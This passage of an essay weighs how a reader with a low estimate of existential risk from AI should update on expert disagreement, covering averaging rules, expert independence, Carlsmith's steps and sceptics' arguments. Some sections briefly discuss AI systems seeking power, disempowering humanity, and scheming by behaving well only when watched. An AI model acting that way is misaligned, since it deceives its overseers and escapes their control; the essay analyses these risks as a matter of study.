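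Parts of the AI dispute look a lot like this. The experts in Field's survey who see AI as a controllable tool also tend to reject the other cluster's views on surrounding questions, such as whether AI systems will have goals of their own. Elga's exception may well apply to LeCun, who has worked-out views on most of these questions. It is much less use to a reader whose 0.1% is a hunch, because that reader has no settled opinions on the surrounding questions that would give them grounds to think the researchers unreliable.

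A safety researcher could equally use the exception to ignore LeCun, and Elga's view would allow the two to go on disagreeing for years. But Elga limits the exception by pointing out that people who share most of an outlook and differ on a few questions should still move substantially towards each other's views on those questions.

### From 0.1% towards 5%

None of this determines what the new number should be. Elga denies that his view amounts to averaging probabilities. Lewis splits the difference between two people at 80% and 40% to get 60%, while conceding in a note that averaging doesn't quite work as a rule. Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the "Equal Weight View"?*, show that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise are untenable. The choice of rule hardly matters at 80% and 40%, where averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 62%, but it matters a lot when the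 probabilities are small.

Take the reader at 0.1% and a single expert at 5%, with equal weight for each. The average of the probabilities is

(0.1% + 5%) / 2 = 2.55%

The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 19. Averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, which is 1 to √(999 × 19), or about 1 to 138. That is a probability of 0.72%.

Averaging the probabilities makes sense if the reader thinks that one of the two estimates reflects the evidence correctly but has no idea which. There is then a 50% chance that 5% is the right figure, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the average whatever the reader's own estimate is. Averaging the log odds makes sense if both estimates are noisy readings of the same evidence, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, measured in odds. The best guess then has odds that are the same factor above the lower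 estimate as below the higher one.

"Equal weight" therefore means different things under the two rules. To reach 2.55%, the reader multiplies their odds by 26, while the expert only halves theirs. To reach 0.72%, both change their odds by a factor of about 7. Averaging the percentages looks fair because both move by the same number of percentage points, but it requires the reader to make a much larger change in what they think the evidence shows.

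The higher opinion dominates the plain average. If the reader had started at one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the plain average would have been 2.50% instead of 2.55%, while averaging the log odds would have given 0.023% instead of 0.72%. But very low answers can dominate the log-odds average. A single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero for any group in which nobody answers 100%, and at least one researcher in twenty did answer 0%.

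The ten imaginary researchers from the discussion of medians, whose answers ran from 0% to 80%, show how large this problem can be. If the 0% stood for 0.01%, averaging their log odds gives about 3.5%. If it stood for one in a billion, the result is about 1.1%. We can't tell from the survey which of these a respondent who typed 0 meant. The median is 5% either way, which is a good reason to use it for large groups.

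The rules give results that are closer to each other as more experts are added. The table assumes that each expert says 5%, has the same weight as the reader, and reached their view independently.

| Experts at 5% | Reader's share of the weight | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2.55% | 0.72% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3.37% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 4.02% | 2.3% |
| 9 | 1/10 | 4.51% | 3.4% |
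| 99 | 1/100 | 4.95% | 4.8% |

If 99 experts disagree with you, your own thinking gets a hundredth of the total weight. Elga admits that this is odd but accepts it. If 99 people as good at arithmetic as you had separately worked out a sum and all got the same answer, different from yours, you would believe them.

The order in which someone takes account of a peer's view and updates on other evidence can also affect the result. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) shows this for giving a peer equal weight in Elga's framework, and plain averaging has the same defect. If the reader and the expert average their probabilities and then learn something with a likelihood ratio of 10, they end up at 20.7%. If they learn it first and then average, they end up at 17.7%. Averaging the log odds gives 6.8% in either order.

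Neither rule is right when the two people have different evidence. Lewis relays an example from Hal Finney in which two coins land heads and each of two people sees one of them. Asked for the probability that both coins are heads, each says 50%. Any average of their answers is 50%, but after hearing the other's answer, each can work out that the probability is 100%, because someone who had seen tails would have said 0%. When people have different evidence, they should combine it, and the result can lie outside the range of their opinions.

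The log-odds rule seems better when a reader and one expert have considered the same arguments, because they disagree about how strongly those arguments support one conclusion. A reader who thinks it quite possible that the expert is right will end up nearer 2.5%. Either way, treating one such expert as an equal multiplies the estimate by seven to twenty-five.

### How many separate opinions there are

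The table gave every expert a separate vote, and real experts may not deserve one each. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between experts whose work they can't assess. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other's
- how many other experts agree with each
- what third parties think of their competence, including formal credentials
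- their interests and biases
- their past record

Credentials don't help much here, since Hinton and LeCun have both won the Turing Award. A novice can watch them debate and notice who answers the other's objections, which Goldman counts as some evidence of superior knowledge. He warns, though, that a quick, smooth reply may only show practice at debating.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a comparison of cancer drug studies in which 38% of those with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those funded by drug companies. With AI it is harder to say in which direction financial interests bias claims, because a lab may profit from making its product sound powerful enough to end the world and also from making it sound safe.

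Goldman thinks experts' track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge today. Laypeople in 2000 couldn't tell whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Confirmation of an existential catastrophe would come too late to help anyone choose an expert, so any useful track record has to come from questions that are settled sooner.

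The second item on the list, agreement, is the one people reach for first, and Goldman shows when it is worthless. Let H be the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, and suppose experts X and Y both warn of it. The likelihood ratio for the two warnings together is

[P(X warns | H) / P(X warns | not H)] × [P(Y warns | X warns, H) / P(Y warns | X warns, not H)]

If Y repeats whatever X says, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X 80% of the time whether or not H is true, because the second bracket is then 0.8/0.8, which is still 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to disagree with X when X is wrong than when X is right.

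Suppose, as an illustration, that a reader starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, and that an expert has a 60% chance of warning if the catastrophe is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and a decision not to warn has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or one half.

| What the reader hears | Combined likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|
| One warning | 3 | 0.30% |
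| One warning and three people who repeat it | 3 | 0.30% |
| One warning and three partly independent ones (each 90% likely if H, 75% if not) | 5.2 | 0.52% |
| Four independent warnings | 81 | 7.5% |
| Four independent warnings, and four independent experts who decline to warn | 5.1 | 0.50% |

The same four experts can leave the reader's estimate at 0.3% or raise it above the researchers' median, depending on how they came to agree. The last row shows that experts who aren't worried also count, even though they get less news coverage.

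Nobody has measured how independent the real experts are, but there are reasons to doubt that thousands of researchers amount to thousands of independent opinions. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* describes a case in which one person sexes chickens by their head movements and millions do it by how the birds strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. When the methods disagree about a bird, the millions' answer deserves no more weight than the one person's, because the millions were all bound to give the same answer. If a hundred safety researchers are worried because of one argument about AI systems seeking power, their agreement is mostly evidence that the argument persuades people like them. The same goes for a hundred sceptics who all reason that AI is only a tool.

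Experts also influence one another's estimates. Hinton's 10–20%, for instance, already takes account of other people's views, so averaging it with those people's estimates counts their views twice and loses much of what Hinton had to add. Lewis recommends keeping two numbers, one "by my lights", before deferring to others, and one "all things considered", after doing so. The first is usually more helpful to publish, and the second is the one to act on. Few lists of P(doom) figures distinguish them.

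*When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that his formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who points out that someone who checks a source's reliability before copying it does add evidence. The formula allows for this, because a follower who would have abandoned an unreliable leader is more likely to agree when the leader is right, which makes the second bracket greater than 1. But to count followers' agreement as further evidence, the reader needs a reason to think that they checked.

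### Whether conciliation defeats itself

Philosophers disagree about how to respond to disagreement, and Lewis says that views as conciliatory as his are in the minority among epistemologists. So a conciliationist who finds that equally able philosophers reject conciliationism should apparently become less conciliatory. The philosopher Brian Weatherson stresses that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position on which peers disagree.

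Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that the view that people should give ground on everything can lead to incoherent advice and must be false. He proposes a partly conciliatory view instead, on which people should give ground on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement. Any workable rule may need some such exception, even though it can look like special pleading, because nobody could follow a rule for long if they had to drop it whenever enough clever people rejected it.

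In 2007, Christensen instead applied his theory to his own case. He wrote that if half the philosophers he regarded as peers read his paper carefully and remained unconvinced, and nothing independent of its arguments suggested that the mistake was theirs, it would be less than fully rational for him to stay as confident as he was. Such disagreement would give him reason to be less confident in his theory, but it wouldn't refute it.

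Lewis proposes being modest about everything except modesty itself, and admits that this is inelegant. He adds that other theories have similar problems when applied to themselves, and that the theory that avoids them most easily, ignoring peers altogether, is the least plausible. Someone who followed it could see all the neighbours' bins out and not wonder whether it was bin day.

The objection has less practical force than it seems to for the reader at 0.1%. Suppose the reader is only half persuaded by conciliationism, and so gives equal weight to staying at 0.1% and to moving to the 0.72% given by the log-odds rule. The plain average is 0.41%, about four times the original estimate. To justify not moving at all, the reader would have to be nearly certain that the experts' disagreement carries no information.

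### Yudkowsky's attack on modesty

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more practical criticism in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). He argues that we should defer to an institution's judgment only when someone who could improve on it would gain by doing so. Short-term share prices meet this condition, because anyone who spots a mistake can make money by trading on it until it disappears. Many institutions don't meet it. Yudkowsky sided with critics of the Bank of Japan who thought its monetary policy was far too tight because, he argued, its officials did not suffer personally for being wrong and outsiders who knew better could not profit by correcting them. He also suspects that much modesty is really a fear of claiming more status than one has.

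His target was wider than Lewis's essay. Lewis posted the essay on the forum LessWrong, under the name Thrasymachus, at about the time the book appeared, and a commenter worried that people would take "modest epistemology" in the book to mean only this strong version.

Lewis's essay replies to arguments of this type. A field with bad incentives can still be more accurate than an outsider. Drug companies, for instance, want favourable results, but they get them more easily when the drug works. Lewis thinks people with a reputation for being right against the consensus resemble venture capitalists, whose bold bets succeed more often than chance would predict but still usually fail. That is his impression, not a measurement, and it leaves open how someone who really could tell when the consensus is wrong should behave.

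By Yudkowsky's test, expert estimates of AI risk deserve less deference than a share price, because nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out, and a researcher who answered 5% when the evidence supported 0.1% loses nothing. But the test doesn't show whether the experts' estimates are too high or too low.

Yudkowsky expects superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, as he and his co-author argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Lewis's kind of modesty would require Yudkowsky to lower his estimate of the risk a long way, just as it would require the reader to raise theirs. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument against modesty, which he supported with examples from economics and medicine. But if bad incentives justify the reader in staying at 0.1% against the experts, they also justify Yudkowsky in staying near certainty. The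 reader can then disagree with him only by answering his arguments about AI.

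## The case for keeping a low estimate

Steadfastness is the view that you may sometimes keep your credence when a peer disagrees. Its defenders object to settling a question by looking only at who believes what and ignoring the arguments. The philosopher Thomas Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, defends a moderate version that he calls the total evidence view. On this view, two people who find that they disagree should consider both their original evidence and the new evidence of how each of them responded to it.

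In Kelly's main example, two people study the same large body of evidence for a hypothesis. One ends up at 80% and the other at 20%, and the evidence supports 20%. If they give each other equal weight, both must move to 50%, whatever the evidence supports. Kelly finds this strange, and it gets stranger when both make a mistake in the same direction. Suppose the evidence supports 30%, but the two have carelessly arrived at 70% and 90%. Averaging their estimates would then make 80% the reasonable credence for both, just because they learned what the other thought.

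He compares opinions to litmus paper. Red litmus paper is evidence of acid because the two tend to go together, and a forecaster's belief that it will rain is evidence of rain for the same reason. Opinions should therefore be considered along with all the other evidence, but they don't justify ignoring the rest.

Kelly also thinks it is wrong to ignore a peer's disagreement. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to several colleagues, each of whom independently says that it is unsound. Although the proof is correct, it would be unreasonable for the mathematician to stay practically certain of it. Even the first colleague's verdict should lower the mathematician's confidence somewhat. If that verdict gave no reason for doubt, the same would be true of each later one, and the mathematician could stay certain no matter how many colleagues disagreed.

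The total evidence view gives the reader at 0.1% less reason to hold firm than it first seems to. It favours whoever judged the evidence better, but bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning to the person doing it, so the reader and Hubinger can both claim its support. How far someone may resist other people's opinions also depends on how strong the original evidence is. The evidence about an unprecedented catastrophe is much weaker than a proof, and Kelly accepts that enough independent opinions can swamp the original evidence almost completely.

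They do have to be independent, like the warnings from Goldman's experts. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that people of his generation who studied at Oxford mostly accepted a certain distinction about truth and meaning, while those who studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and who couldn't believe this was a coincidence.

Some philosophers think the same evidence can make more than one credence reasonable. Kelly agrees, and gives the example of two people, one at 70% and the other slightly lower, who have always considered each other's credence perfectly reasonable. Christensen doubts that people can maintain this attitude when they have to make a real decision. In his example, a doctor gives a diagnosis a probability of 65% and a colleague gives it 35%. If the doctor admits that his colleague's figure is equally well supported, he can hardly prescribe an excruciating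 treatment just because 65% is his own number. Estimates of 0.1% and 5% for existential risk from AI are also much further apart than the two credences in Kelly's example.

### Whether 10% can be an absurd answer

Christensen says the diner can dismiss the friend's answer of $450 per share because a very reliable test rules it out and the friend evidently didn't apply that test. Kelly gives a simpler explanation, which is that the diner's knowledge of the total bill outweighs any evidence the friend's opinion could provide.

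It isn't reasonable to dismiss an answer just because it looks obviously wrong. Christensen imagines two savants who can "see" whether an eight-digit number is prime and are very rarely mistaken. If a number looks prime to one and not to the other, neither may dismiss the other's answer, however obvious their own seems.

A sceptic who finds 10% crazy is in the savant's position unless they can point to something like the bill, which must be much more reliable than the estimates it overrules and must have been overlooked by the other side. The fact that AI has never killed everyone doesn't qualify, because every researcher who answered 5% or 10% knew that. "Somebody would switch it off" doesn't qualify either. The two sides disagree about whether that would work, so a sceptic who used it to dismiss the other side would violate Independence.

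Some estimates of extinction risk are inconsistent with the same person's other beliefs. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 at 10% and the chance of superintelligence by then at 3%, but thinks only superintelligence could kill everyone. The last two answers imply that the chance of extinction from AI by 2036 is at most 3%, and you don't need a view about AI to see that. But the person could fix the inconsistency either by raising the 3% or by lowering the 10%.

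Without such a test, a sceptic has to defend 0.1% with arguments about AI itself. Those who have tried often end up with much higher estimates.

### Low priors and failed prophecies

One reason to start with a low estimate is that humanity has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries. If the risk of extinction had been 0.1% per century, our species would have had only about a 5% chance of lasting this long, so the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural hazards is probably lower than 0.1% per century. But people lived through nearly all of those centuries without advanced technology, so their survival is poor evidence about the risk from AI.

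The record of new technologies is more relevant, and Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn it into a probability. After n cases without a disaster, the rule puts the chance of one in the next case at 1/(n+2). Fifty transformative technologies that didn't wipe us out would give about 2% for the fifty-first, and getting down to 0.1% would take 998. A sceptic can fairly object that the rule gives the first case a 50% chance of disaster, which is far too high for a technology like the printing press. Starting with a lower probability gives a lower answer, but that answer then depends mostly on the starting probability rather than on the record.

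Failed prophecies of doom are a reason to give less weight to new ones, because they show that people often predict disaster when none is coming. They bring the likelihood ratio for a warning closer to 1, but they don't make a warning evidence of safety. The count of failures is also biased, because anyone alive to make it will find that every past prediction of human extinction failed.

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines a low starting point with a low opinion of the arguments. The author dismisses long lists of unsupported claims and treats what remains as variations on one thought, that powerful systems can do unpredictable things. The author counts all of it together as one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise an estimate of 0.1% to 0.2%. However, the author starts from a prediction market at 13%, which one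 bit raises to 23% (the post mistakenly gives 30%), and describes a range of 2–20% as "very low". Two people who agree on how weak the arguments are could therefore still differ by a factor of a hundred because they started from different estimates.

### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Many stories of AI catastrophe involve an intelligence explosion, in which each improved AI makes the next improvement faster and people lose control within months or days. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that this requires an extraordinary rate of growth for which there is little evidence. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A single slow step, such as running experiments or building chips, can also hold back the whole process.

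Even if AI speeds up AI research, progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work needed for each improvement. Suppose each generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, each round takes three quarters as long as the previous one, and progress accelerates. If each improvement takes three times as much work, each round takes 50% longer, and progress slows down even though the researchers keep getting faster.

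In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for work on black holes, sees nothing close to a self-sustaining process of AI improvement. He accepts that systems already improve parts of themselves. One, AlphaEvolve, has found better algorithms for training the language model it runs on, but people designed the framework and chose the objective. He compares creating such a process to making life from ordinary chemicals. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the components, but reactions that work separately often fail when combined, and nobody has assembled a living cell. He also asks what objective a machine could have optimised to discover calculus or the theory of evolution.

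The comparison with biology is a good reminder that having the parts is different from having the whole. It is less persuasive as a forecast, because an AI company doesn't need a fully automated process. Progress could still be very fast if people keep supplying the occasional new idea while machines do nearly everything else.

Someone could also accept everything Thorstad and Klainerman say and still worry. People could build capable systems gradually and then put them in charge of too much, which could lead to a catastrophe. Slower progress should make this less likely, since it leaves more time to notice problems, but doubts about an intelligence explosion aren't enough on their own to justify an estimate as low as 0.1%.

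### Whether AI is easy to control

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the machine learning researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have more control over an AI than parents have over a child or employers over an employee. Developers can inspect and change every number inside a neural network, choose everything it learns from, and rerun it in as many test situations as they like, none of which a parent can do with a child. Training adjusts the whole network towards the behaviour they reward. Belrose and Pope also expect models to pick up human values fairly easily, because these values appear throughout the text that models learn from.

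If Belrose and Pope are right, the problem that worries safety researchers most is an ordinary engineering task. The main difficulty is that developers can read all the numbers in a model without knowing what they do, and can reward only the behaviour they are able to judge. A system with good values may get the same rewards as one that behaves well because it is being watched. Belrose and Pope think training would tend to remove this kind of scheming, since it takes effort and earns no extra reward. People can investigate whether it does by studying real systems, without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

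### Who goes into AI safety

The sceptics' other main argument is about the people who give high estimates. In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere points out that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and that no comparable group has spent as long looking for arguments that it isn't. Someone who hears the case and thinks it has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right will usually move on to something else. Sempere quotes colleagues who compare this with Christian apologetics, where believers have a prepared answer to every common objection because far more people work full-time defending the faith than attacking it.

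A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 able people examine the argument for AI risk and 100 find it convincing. Half of the convinced go to work in AI safety, as do 1% of the rest. The field then has 59 members, and 50 of them (about 85%) find the argument convincing, even though only 10% of the people who examined it did.

Sempere also distrusts some of the ways the community has persuaded people. He was involved with a rationality camp for teenagers, and thinks that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods makes them receptive to strange ideas, whether or not the ideas are true. He notices that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, often raise their estimates of the risk. They may hear better arguments there, but social pressure would have the same effect.

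None of this shows that the arguments are wrong, as Sempere's colleagues say. Defenders of evolution once had similar collections of ready answers to creationists. Selection does weaken the evidence from safety specialists' worry and from how often their side seems to win debates. It affects the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers much less, because most of them had never chosen to work on safety. Inside AI companies, selection could instead lower estimates, if people who fear the technology tend to avoid building it.

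Sempere estimated the probability of doom at about 10%. He was arguing against people who put it at 80% or more by 2070, and he thought something had gone wrong when anyone treated catastrophe as almost certain. A reader whose estimate is 0.1% can reasonably use his reasons for distrusting the specialists, but those reasons didn't bring his own estimate close to 0.1%.

### Multiplying six steps

The most explicit way to reach a very low estimate is to break the catastrophe into steps that must all happen, then multiply their probabilities. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report on AI systems that seek power, estimating each step's probability on the assumption that all the earlier steps had happened. *AI Probability Trees*, a summary of his thinking, stresses that he no longer fully endorses the numbers, but they have become the standard example.

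| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Halved |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at advanced tasks and can plan | 65% | 32.5% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 40% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 32.5% |
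| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 20% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 47.5% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.08% |

Halving Carlsmith's probability for each of the six steps makes the total 64 times lower, slightly below the reader's 0.1%. No single number in the last column looks extreme. The oddest is the 47.5%, which would mean that permanently disempowering nearly everyone has only about an even chance of being an existential catastrophe. If that step stays at 95% and only the other five are halved, the total is 0.16%.

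Carlsmith himself moved in the opposite direction. By May 2022 his estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% each, Trump's chance of surviving all six was about 2%, but he won the nomination. One surprise doesn't prove that the 2% was unreasonable, but Yudkowsky thinks the method pushes almost any estimate down, because people are reluctant to say 98% even when they should. If each of six stages has a probability of 95%, the chance of all six is 74%, but a cautious person who says 80% for each gets 26%.

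People also forget to update as they go down the list. By the fourth stage, they should be imagining a Trump who has already won several contests they expected him to lose. Halving all six of Carlsmith's probabilities for AI can involve the same mistake. Multiplying them is correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But suppose the reader halves every step for the same reason, a suspicion that AI will only ever be a tool. If that suspicion has a 50% chance of being right, and would rule out catastrophe, the total should fall by half, from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Halving all six steps lowers it to 0.08% because it counts one doubt six times. To get 0.08% from this doubt alone, the reader would have to be more than 98% sure that AI will only ever be a tool.

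Another complaint is that the list covers only one route to disaster, leaving out people who deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe and everything after 2070. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, objected in his review of the report that it is more natural to list the many ways things could go wrong than the many things that must all go wrong. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a similar worry in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely than how it could avoid catastrophe. If reaching safety takes six steps, each with a 90% chance of success, there is a 47% chance that at least one fails.

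This shows that the framing matters a lot, but not that the higher number is right. A list of things that must go right can leave out second chances, just as a list of things that must go wrong can leave out other routes to disaster. Sempere complains that people around him expected him to simply accept that multiplying steps is a biased method. He would give some weight to that possibility and some to the possibility that a catastrophe really does need several things to go wrong. He also distrusts long chains of reasoning with vague concepts. His example is a tax on land values, which looks perfectly efficient in theory until somebody has to measure what the land alone is worth.

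### Average risk and typical risk

Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, reached a low number by applying a different method to steps like Carlsmith's. Bates entered *'Dissolving' AI Risk* in a competition run by the Future Fund, a charitable foundation that wanted to test its own estimate of 15%. Bates asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, for the probabilities of six such steps, assuming that somebody builds AI with general abilities like ours. The group's average answers multiply to 18.7%.

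Bates then had a computer pick a person's answer at random, separately for each question, and multiply the six answers. After 5,000 rounds, just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the results' odds corresponds to a probability of 1.6%.

The results cluster at the low end because the probabilities are multiplied, so high answers can't offset low ones. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% leaves the total unchanged. With six uncertain steps, there is a good chance that at least one will be low, which is enough to make the total low.

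Critics agreed that the results were lopsided but disputed that 1.6% was the right summary. The plain average of the same results was about 9.6%. Bates later compared the problem to buying a house in an area where a bad electrician wired about 18% of the houses. Each house he wired has a 50% chance of catching fire each year and every other house has a 1% chance, so the average risk is about 10%. The typical house is quite safe, but a buyer who can't find out who did the wiring should assume a 10% chance of fire each year and insure the house accordingly. In the same way, someone who thinks AI is probably harmless but might be extremely dangerous has to use the plain average as their overall credence.

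Bates advised paying less attention to any single number and finding out whether the risk we face is low or high, because the best response to a 1% risk is very different from the best response to a 50% risk. The 1.6% figure can also be defended as a way of pooling opinions, if the answers are noisy estimates based on the same evidence. But the essay presents its results as a spread of possible risks, and 1.6% is not the chance of catastrophe implied by that spread.

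Mixing different people's answers can also distort the average estimate. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives totals of one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer instead picks each step's answer at random from either person, the average total is only 2.6%, because nearly every combination includes a few 10% answers. The effect was milder in Bates's data. Keeping each person's six answers together raised the plain average from about 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds gave 2.3%.

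For a reader who puts the risk at 0.1%, the useful part of the essay is its argument that the risk could well be far below the average estimate. Someone can accept that argument and still have an overall estimate of 10%.

### What AI progress in 2026 has changed

Some sceptical arguments look weaker now than when they were made. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), Mohamed El Louadi called current models "narrow, statistically trained artefacts". Less than a year later, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a million-dollar prize. According to Klainerman, as many as 10,000 AI agents reportedly worked on it together. El Louadi also pointed out that gains on a well-known exam for language models had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, although research spending had risen. But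 scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains on any exam shrink as models approach full marks.

He argued more broadly that nobody had seen an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since the mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea. This was always weak evidence, because for nearly all of that time no machine could do useful AI research, so even people who expected an explosion eventually didn't expect it then.

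Klainerman was writing after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and his doubts hold up better against it. He distinguishes between proving a theorem and inventing the ideas that explain it. Abel proved that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree, but Galois found the theory that shows why, and that theory transformed algebra. AI has now done a great deal of work like Abel's. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that within a few years it will also propose new conjectures and definitions. Klainerman considers it irresponsible to say this with such confidence. Even if Klainerman is right, it isn't obvious that a system would need to match Galois to be dangerous.

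Mathematical results have little bearing on the other arguments. They don't show whether AI systems will seek power, whether developers can shape those systems' values, or whether people who work on AI safety were worried before they started. They also don't change the low starting probability for unprecedented disasters, except that a disaster that requires very capable machines is easier to imagine now that such machines are arriving.

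In Carlsmith's chain, this progress bears mainly on the first two steps, whether people can build such systems and whether they will want to. If the reader who halved all six probabilities now sets those two to 100% and leaves the other four unchanged, the total rises from 0.08% to 0.6%. With Carlsmith's original numbers for the other four steps, the total would be 9.9%.

A reader can still get to 0.1% from there. If they accept Carlsmith's 95% probability that permanently disempowering humanity would be an existential catastrophe, they need something like a 9% chance that alignment is much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, a 14% chance that such systems then seek power and do enormous damage, and a 9% chance that people fail to stop them. Somebody who agrees with Belrose and Pope might well accept the first estimate. The second and third apply only if Belrose and Pope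 are wrong, so the reader would need other reasons for them.

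## The case that very small estimates are overconfident

A sceptic can have a good argument that AI is safe and still trust it too much. Suppose the argument implies that the chance of an existential catastrophe is one in a million. If there is also a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, most of the risk comes from that possibility.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this thought to scientific safety reports. A report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion gives that chance on the assumption that its reasoning is correct. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

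P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. The report supplies only P(X|A), and readers have to estimate the rest for themselves.

In the paper's example, a seemingly solid argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The second term is therefore one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times the report's figure. If the disaster happened, the most likely explanation would be that the report was wrong, since the alternative is a one-in-a-billion accident. A report that calls the disaster impossible has the same problem, because it sets only the first term to zero.

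The correction makes little difference to moderate estimates. A small chance of error might turn 10% into 10.001%, which nobody would notice.

Ord and colleagues distinguish mistakes in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, and in the calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory of his time didn't include radioactivity, which heats the planet from within. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

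The rate of such failures is hard to estimate. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a biomedical database, but one analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying slips that needn't have changed any conclusion. Physicists may well make fewer errors than medical researchers, but it would be surprising if their error rate were a million times lower.

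The argument also applies to itself. Ord and colleagues suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example would then be about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure.

### How the collider safety arguments fared

Their main example is particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself until it consumed the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One team used the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate that the risk was at most 2 in a billion per year.

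The derivation took about thirty steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the limit.

Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found mistakes in how the physicists had interpreted their own results. The team wrote that its limit of 2 in a billion per year made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but over that time the limit allows for one expected destruction of the Earth. Another group wrote that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew that phrase and said that the theoretical case against strangelets was convincing on its own. By then the original version had helped the collider get permission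 to start.

In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent had suggested a reason for such lapses. In ordinary research, scientists can sensibly ignore a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, but when they are trying to rule out the end of the world, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarmingly high.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom identified another gap. Their paper *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) pointed out that people can only observe that their own planet has survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. They offered a corrected limit of one in a trillion per year. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the correction contained a "fundamental error".

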